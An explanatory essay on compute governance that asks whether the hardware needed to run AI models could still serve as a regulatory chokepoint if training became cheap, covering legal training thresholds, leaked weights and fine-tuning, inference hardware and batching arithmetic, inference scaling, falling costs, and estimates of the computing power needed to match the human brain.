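# Inference and deployment compute as a chokepoint when AI training is cheap

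## Why would control move from training AI to running it?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it depends on. Companies train and run today's leading AI systems on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. Governments can count those chips, restrict their sale or demand reports on their use. Most proposals focus on training, since that step has needed the most hardware in one place. It is less settled whether governments could still limit what people do with a capable system by limiting the hardware it runs on, if such systems became cheap to train or outsiders got hold of a finished one.

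Today's AI systems are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. During training, the developer passes a large body of data through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the outputs improve. Inference means using the finished weights to answer a question, write a program or control a machine. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run many copies of the model, each working on its own task.

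Engineers measure both training and running AI in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. FLOP measures the total amount of computing, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, would therefore keep about a thousand A100s busy for a year if none idled. The later H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and is a common yardstick. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same peak speed.

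Training a model takes far more computing than using it once. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that most AI computing goes to inference, because models are used so many times. Before ChatGPT's release, Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload, and Google put it at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

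### Why regulators took hold of training

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make hardware easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Chips are excludable, meaning that the owner can keep others from using them, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

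Sastry and colleagues also caution that an owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who finds the building won't know from that alone what its computers are doing, since most data centres also handle ordinary work.

None of these properties is unique to training. Regulators focused on training because it happens before a model can do any harm, and because models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing to train it, a pattern described by what are known as scaling laws. Heim and Koessler report that the computing used to train AI models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024.

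In the best-known case for compute governance, Sastry and colleagues also argued for rules on development because they expected rules on deployment to miss too much. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, weights spread easily, and the output of one copy, such as the design of a pathogen, can do damage far from the computer that produced it. Their first suggested guardrail against overreach is to leave small-scale computing unregulated. Moving control from training AI to running it therefore means regulating the stage they already considered harder to control.

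### Training thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent, and it can change the number as algorithms and hardware improve. A much lower line of 10^23 FLOP helps to determine which models count as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

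Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but kept the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

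In the United States, California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also required reporting of any networked cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Heim and Koessler note that such a rule applies to the possession of hardware, which the owner can use to run models as well as train them.

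Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds only as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. More compute also costs more money, so most small firms stay below the threshold. At 2024 rental prices, the chips for the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. Models above the threshold would then be examined properly, and the results, rather than the FLOP count, would decide which precautions the developer must take. Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is only loosely linked to risk. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a more pragmatic argument that there may be no other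 workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, and that where companies only have to register, a company flagged by mistake just has some extra paperwork.

Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the correlation is too unstable to write into law. She observes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that small models keep overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a small model trained on far more data can use as much training compute as a large one. Hooker adds that training thresholds ignore gains from letting a model compute for longer on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies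 this as a way to lift a model below a threshold to the level of those above it. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and would combine it with other measures in a risk index.

Some of the trouble she predicted has arrived. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. By mid-2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher European threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

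Having many models above the training compute threshold mostly means extra work for regulators and companies. Cheap training would worsen the other weakness Hooker pointed to, capable models that fall below the threshold, because a dangerous model could then fall far below it. Heim and Koessler considered this and accepted that a move away from deep learning could make training compute a poor guide to risk, or no guide at all, but they expected any such change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

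### How training could stop being the gate

The most direct route would be a learning algorithm that needs much less compute. The version that people have worked out in most detail is brain-like AI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies this possibility, estimates the ratio of the compute needed to train an AI to the compute needed to run it. His estimate is about seven orders of magnitude lower when he bases it on brains than when he extrapolates from language models, and he says he has no great explanation for the gap. He also thinks a start-up or a university group could plausibly discover such an algorithm, since people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. All of this is conjecture about a system that nobody has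 built. If it is right, a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP could be well above the training runs that matter most.

People can get a trained model without doing any new research if its weights are published or stolen. Some developers release their weights for anyone to download, and Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal weights that developers keep private. The original developer may have paid $70 million for the training run and met every legal duty attached to it. The next holder pays only for storage and a download, and rules triggered by a training threshold don't apply to them because they do no training.

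Somebody who does want to change the model can do so with little compute. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on an existing model, can teach it a new skill or remove a safeguard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that this typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler give a similar figure, though the highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Leading laboratories have since put much more compute into the later stages of training, but a person who starts from their finished weights doesn't have to repeat that work.

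Distillation is a related shortcut, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that nearly matches its teacher's abilities using less than 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the European rules might still cover the student under their separate capability test.

Byrnes concludes that the dispute over training costs matters little for governance, because once one group has paid for an expensive training run, leaked weights and fine-tuning would give everyone else much the same capability as cheap training would. This seems mostly right, although good security can protect weights for a while, which is no longer possible for an algorithm once it has been published. Expensive training also leaves governments with only a handful of organisations to watch. Still, the similarity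 makes the question about hardware for running AI worth asking, even for readers who think brain-like AI is unlikely.

### The chokepoint argument

A file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it on a machine. That is the basis for treating hardware as a chokepoint after training has ceased to be one, and the full argument has four premises:

1. The dangerous use needs at least N copies running at the same time.
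2. Each copy needs at least an amount H of hardware, which one can state in H100-equivalents.
3. The total exceeds the detection limit D, the smallest amount of hardware in one place that inspectors or intelligence agencies would reliably notice. In symbols, N × H > D.
4. States can act on what they detect, and can do so in time.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, which can easily happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy needs one H100-equivalent and that inspectors reliably notice 1,000 or more in one place. An operation with 10,000 copies is ten times over this detection threshold, but one with 50 copies is far below it. If 50 copies are enough to do the harm, the need for hardware offers no protection. Now suppose an engineer cuts the hardware each copy needs to a twentieth. The 10,000 copies then fit on 500 H100-equivalents, which is also below the threshold.

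A limit on chips "in one place" is easier to avoid with inference than with training. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, which has kept them close together on fast networks. Copies working on separate tasks exchange much less, so their owner can scatter them. If 10,000 copies each use one H100-equivalent, spreading them over 20 sites puts 500 H100-equivalents at each site, again below the limit in this example. Inspectors also have only a single event to prevent in training, whereas they have to control inference for as long as anyone holds the weights.

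Estimates of H vary enormously. Byrnes gives 75% odds that one gaming PC could run a human-level brain-like AI at human speed, and says this would make hopes of preventing dangerous AI through regulation and monitoring less plausible. H is higher if good results require heavy computing on every task, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that open weights would matter somewhat less in that case. D depends partly on the law. A duty to declare hardware, such as the one in a draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would lower D for owners who comply.

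Acting on a detection is a separate problem. A fine of 3% of turnover can influence a company that sells in Europe, but it has little effect on the criminal groups and hostile states that Sastry and colleagues say might steal model weights. If a government is running the copies, only other governments can respond.

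## What hardware does it take to run one of today's models?

The chokepoint argument depends on H, the hardware that one copy needs. For today's language models, H follows fairly directly from the model's size and the chip's specifications. A reasonably capable model runs on one gaming card. The largest open models need a server with several data-centre chips, but that server can run many copies at once, so H is less fixed than the argument assumes.

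### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The computer first loads the model's weights into the fast memory attached to its AI chip or graphics card. It then handles each request in two stages.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. For each token, it does one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 40 billion weights therefore needs about 80 billion operations per token, plus some more to relate each token to the ones before it. The chip stores some of the results in a "KV cache" (short for keys and values) so it doesn't have to process the prompt again later.

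The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip can't work on several at once. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, read the KV cache, and add an entry to it.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an informal analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that each stage of inference takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower. In prefill, arithmetic is slower because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. In decode, moving the data takes longer. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it decodes for a single user with 16-bit weights, it has one operation to do per byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

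The weights and the KV cache have to fit in memory, which sets the minimum hardware. The speed for one user can't exceed the chip's memory bandwidth (the number of bytes it can read per second) divided by the number of bytes it must read per token.

### One copy on a gaming card

A model with 40 billion weights takes up 80 GB at 16 bits per weight, the precision at which developers commonly publish. Users can round the weights to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, which shrinks them to about 20 GB. They then fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that reads about 1.8 TB per second. Because the card has to read all 20 GB for each token, it can generate at most about 90 tokens per second for one user. That ceiling is higher than the speed of most commercial services, which delivered roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second in spot checks by Epoch AI in 2026.

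Forty billion weights is also about the most that this card can hold. Epoch AI's estimate allows slightly more than half a byte for each weight, about 7 GB of KV cache for a context of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for the software. The card cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI made the estimate in 2025.

Longer texts reduce both the size of the model that fits on a card and the speed at which it runs. At 20,000 tokens, a typical output length for reasoning models at the time, Epoch AI puts the cache at about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion weights. The card also has to read the cache for every token, so a 7 GB cache lowers the maximum speed of the model with 40 billion weights from 90 tokens per second to about 67. Real software runs somewhat slower than these maximums.

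### A model too large for one chip

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Holding them would take 16 of the gaming cards or seven 80 GB H100s. An owner would probably use a standard server with eight H100s.

The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 32 billion in this case. The memory still has to hold all trillion weights, because different tokens use different ones. But for a single user the chips read only about 16 GB per token, less than for the much smaller model above.

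A model can also run without AI chips, but slowly. A workstation with 600 GB of ordinary memory, reading 400 GB per second, could in principle produce 25 tokens per second. It would take a long time to process a long prompt, because ordinary processors are poor at the arithmetic of prefill. According to Epoch AI, people can also run models above the 40-billion-parameter limit on gaming cards by keeping part of the weights outside the card's memory, but the models usually run much slower that way.

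### Why many copies are cheaper than one

A server handling one request at a time reads billions of weights from memory for each token it generates, and uses each weight once per read. Batching means processing many requests together, so that each read serves all of them.

Epoch AI worked this through for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which amounts to roughly 180 H100-equivalents. Each request in the example has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Reading the full set of weights 1,000 times takes about 869 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading that user's KV cache, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can do arithmetic for one group of prompts while it reads memory for another group's answers. The time to serve B users is therefore the larger of 869 + 0.5B and 1.5B milliseconds, which gives these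 speeds:

| Copies served together | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 333 |

The first hundred copies barely slow each other down. (The top rows somewhat understate the speed, because a rack with few users doesn't need to read every expert.) At about 870 copies, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more only slows each copy. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at 130 copies.

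Real racks fall well short of this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of the previous version of the model. The formulas fit best when chips were assumed to reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. But most large providers probably use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This can triple decode speed. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens per second for the rack. This is an extrapolation, because even the largest test runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

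That works out at about 5,600 tokens per second per chip. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept, and at that speed one chip can serve about 160 copies. A lone copy would need three of these chips just to hold the weights. Batching therefore cuts the hardware per copy by a factor of roughly 500, although the lone copy would also run several times faster.

The advantage of batching is much smaller for copies that process a lot of text at once, as AI agents do when working on large programs. Epoch AI's capacity estimates fall about fortyfold when the prompt grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One chip would then serve about four copies, and batching would save a factor of 12. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the estimate treats every request as new, while an agent's operator can keep the KV cache from one step to the next.

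Providers also must choose between cost and speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the cost of a token as the time it takes to generate, multiplied by the number of chips and divided by the number of users in the batch. A larger batch spreads the cost over more users but makes each wait longer. In Erdil's simplest model, the fastest service costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. The range is much wider in practice because the network between chips has limited speed.

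An owner can benefit from batching without thousands of customers, because copies of a model running together share one set of weights. N copies need W + N × K of memory, where W is the size of the weights and K is the size of one copy's KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, W is 500 GB, and K is about 0.3 GB at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB at 128,000. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so it could hold about 30 copies even at 128,000 tokens each. If its chips reached 30% of their peak memory speed, each copy would produce around 12 tokens per second, and speculative decoding might double or triple that.

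The first copy therefore needs a whole server, but the next 29 need almost no extra hardware. Measuring H on a single copy and multiplying it by N will greatly overestimate what a small fleet requires. The saving depends on the copies having identical weights, and copies of a brain-like AI that keeps learning as it works may not.

### Spending more computing on each answer

The calculations so far give the hardware needed to produce tokens at a certain speed, but not the number of tokens a task takes, which has grown. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in a long chain of text before it answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it compute for longer. Getting better results this way is called inference scaling, and it can be very expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI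 spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a later model, o3, at its highest setting on a set of visual puzzles.

As a result, a model no longer has a single level of ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats a model's score as a function of how much one spends on running it. One way to compare models is to find the lowest spending at which each reaches a given score. Likewise, H has a definite value only once we specify how well the copy must perform and how long it may take.

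In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what this means for regulators. He cites an estimate that using ten times more computing on a task improves results about as much as three to ten times more pre-training (the first and largest stage of training). The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Most of his conclusions concern a scenario in which pre-trained models stay at roughly the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, and further progress comes from using more computing on each task after release.

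In that scenario, a developer could run fewer copies of a new model at first. The chips that trained a leading model can normally run many copies of it as soon as training ends. If each copy needs 100 times more computing to perform well, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems would also cost more, because each tenfold increase in computing per task can raise the price up to tenfold. Ord thinks they might cost more than human workers for a while. Governments could then see demonstrations, and researchers could do safety work, before the systems had large effects on society.

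Stolen weights would be worth somewhat less, since a thief who wanted to use the model at scale would still have to pay for the computing. Ord argues that models with openly published weights would become less useful and less worrying for the same reason. Access would also become less equal, because rich users could buy better results than poor ones. A user could spend 1,000 times more on one hard mathematics problem than on an easy question. Serving each additional customer would cost developers more, which might make it easier for smaller firms to compete.

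All of this would help a government that wants hardware to act as a brake, because it raises H. But Ord also expects the ease of spreading inference over many sites to weaken the monitoring of data centres, export controls on chips, and rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. He expects training thresholds to weaken too. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more computing on each task. He doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He does want them to test models with generous computing budgets, and suggests a lower threshold for models specially trained to reason at length.

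Ord makes an exception to his point about stolen and open weights for some people who misuse a model and only need it to do well on a few hard tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They can spend heavily on each task, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for them. Limited hardware may not stop them, because they can often wait. A task that normally takes ten minutes would take about 17 hours with 100 times more computing on the same machine. For this kind of misuse, inference scaling can weaken the chokepoint.

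It is less clear how long the extra computation will be needed. Developers can distil a model that reasons at length into a new one that gives similar answers with less computation. Ord points to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by repeating this process. With its full search through possible moves, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without any search, it reached 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord doubts this will work as well for language models and notes nobody had yet shown that it did.

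However, more ordinary improvements have quickly reduced the cost. In a reply to Ord's concern, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be reversed in two to three years.

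Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, limited spending on each task to between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost. It found that the length of the tasks models could complete grew just as fast under these limits. Total spending per task can rise because models now take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Ord's conclusions therefore seem most relevant to the first year or two after a new ability appears, and less relevant to what people can do with it later.

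### How fast the requirements fall

The most direct evidence comes from models that people can run at home. Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size, using results from 2023 to August 2025. The small models matched the leading models' earlier scores after an average of 6.3 months on a composite index of several tests, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, o1 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

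Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The larger gap on LM Arena is consistent with this, though LM Arena is itself an imperfect measure. The comparison also assumes a context of only 8,000 tokens. By 2026, programming sessions could easily run to several hundred thousand tokens, and a gaming card has little memory for a cache that large. The 6-to-12-month figure is therefore better evidence of the lag in answering questions than of the lag in the long independent work that worries people most.

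The lag is shorter when open models of any size are counted. Epoch AI found that between January and about May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The average can understate the lag. In May 2026 the most capable open model, Kimi K2.6, had about the same score that GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Running Kimi K2.6 well takes a multi-chip server, which costs far more than a gaming card but which a small company can easily afford.

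Prices also indicate how fast requirements fall, but studies of them disagree widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the yearly declines in Epoch AI's study ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

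Price per token can mislead because newer models often use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had too little data on programming to be sure that the cost fell there at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because developers keep spending more than they save to reach higher scores.

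Zhu finds a much slower decline. The price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline in the last seven months. An earlier version of the study also reported a decline in the price per completed task, but Zhu has withdrawn that result because the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also cites a newer estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the cost of a completed task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and says the withdrawn data can't be used to test it.

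The studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Zhu's index tracks list prices across the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose, while the other studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. The cheapest way matters more for a limit on hardware, because someone with a few chips and a harmful purpose will look for the most efficient model that can do the job.

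However, prices also fall when providers accept lower profits or chips get cheaper, neither of which changes the number of H100-equivalents a task needs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can offer, and subtracting the fall in chip prices. They found that better models and software accounted for an improvement of about threefold a year, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, work that needs 90 H100-equivalents today would need 10 in two years. The minimum memory for a single copy of a model may fall more slowly, since some of the savings come from using fewer tokens, which doesn't shrink the weights.

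## How much computing power would one brain-like AI need?

Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so nobody can measure how much computing power one would need. Estimates start from the human brain, which already does everything the AI would have to do. If a given number of arithmetic operations per second could reproduce the brain's performance, that number would be enough for the AI with the right software. An AI that works differently from the brain might need less.

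Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares estimating this computing power to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. An engineer can count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but can't tell from the count whether fewer would do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. His figures cover only the arithmetic because he assumes the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

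An estimate based on the brain could be too low or too high. It would be too low if neurons do more than researchers think, if digital chips are bad at something living cells do efficiently, or if engineers never found the brain's method and had to make up for it with more computation. It could be too high because much of the brain's activity may be a workaround for its materials. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, keep it small and run it on very little energy. Parts of the brain also handle things an AI wouldn't need, such as the sense of smell, though Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks leaving these out would save only a factor of about two.

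### Counting the signals

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or "spike", to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce this process:

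FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses lie between 10^14 and 10^15. For the firing rate, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, far below the 100 per second used in several older estimates. His main reason is energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

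The number of FLOP per spike depends on how much of the synapse's chemistry matters. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP. That covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for processes neuroscientists don't yet understand. The full range is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

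Carlsmith doesn't widen this range to account for learning or the brain's other signals. He expects learning to need no more than another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The other signals include chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding tissue, and some of the brain's other cells also seem to take part in signalling. He accepts that some of these processes affect what people can do, but most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, so he thinks they would need little extra arithmetic.

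The method counts arithmetic only when a spike arrives at a synapse. Some simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem, but experts disagree about how well ordinary graphics chips can avoid them.

### How complicated is one neuron?

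The formula leaves out the work of calculating when each neuron fires. This might seem negligible, since the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But a simulation may have to check each neuron every millisecond or so, while a typical synapse receives a spike at most about once a second. The two differences roughly cancel out. The cost then depends on how detailed a model of the neuron the simulation needs, and Carlsmith compares several:

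| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| The simple function used in artificial neural networks, every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns, every 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, every 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| A large neural network trained to imitate one cortical neuron, every 1 ms | 10^21 |

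Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model already contains more detail than necessary, so he again uses 10^17 FLOP/s as his high figure.

The figure of 10^21 comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron would fire. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. This suggests that a neuron may do a good deal of processing in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. If every neuron in the brain needed a network of the larger size, running one copy of a brain-like AI would take about two million H100s.

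Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a much smaller network might do the same job. They also tried to reproduce every spike, but many parts of the brain may rely only on how often a neuron fires. And a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, may take a supercomputer to forecast.

The shape of dendrites is another reason to expect a lower computing requirement. They branch like a tree, which limits how many separate operations they can perform on their inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update without dendritic processing and 1,120 FLOP if ten branches each do some processing. However, dendrites could still multiply his total by 100 or more if a simulation had to recompute the branches every millisecond rather than only when spikes arrive.

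Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teach a living neuron to do something that their network could do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figures. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Estimates that don't count synapses

Carlsmith also considers three methods that avoid counting synapses. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, estimates how much computing power that work takes, and scales up to the whole brain. The retina is often used because scientists know roughly what it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and movement across the whole retina takes about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina,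 depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use. That gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Neural networks that predict its output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Retina-based estimates are too far apart to narrow the range much. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, though he treats similar estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

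The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, any computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit. Anders Sandberg, who studies the future of technology, divided the brain's 20 watts of power by this minimum and found that the brain could perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than this kind of limit allows, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

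The communication method compares the signal traffic in the brain with the traffic in existing computers. AI Impacts, a research group, assumed that both have the same ratio of traffic to arithmetic, and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate but did not vet it.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His median estimate for the type of brain model he studied most closely is also about 10^15. These are personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

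### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula but argues for the lower end of each range. He is asking what it would take to run an AI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His argument has five steps:

1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses. Byrnes traces the figure of 10^15 to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times and treated all neurons as if they were one especially well-connected type.
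2. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and probably closer to 0.1. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second in total.
3. Each spike needs about one FLOP. Byrnes cites a paper in which the processing in a cortical neuron's dendrites amounts to little more than simple logic, which might need even less.
4. Engineers who understand the brain's algorithm can program it directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. Byrnes guesses that this saves a factor of about 100.
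5. He still adopts 10^14 FLOP/s, without taking off the factor of 100, and calls it a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card when he wrote in January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13.

Ordinary computers illustrate the saving in the fourth step. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few operations, but it would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes later added the example of a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a Super Nintendo console exactly. The console itself ran at about 3 megahertz, and less exact imitations had run its games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

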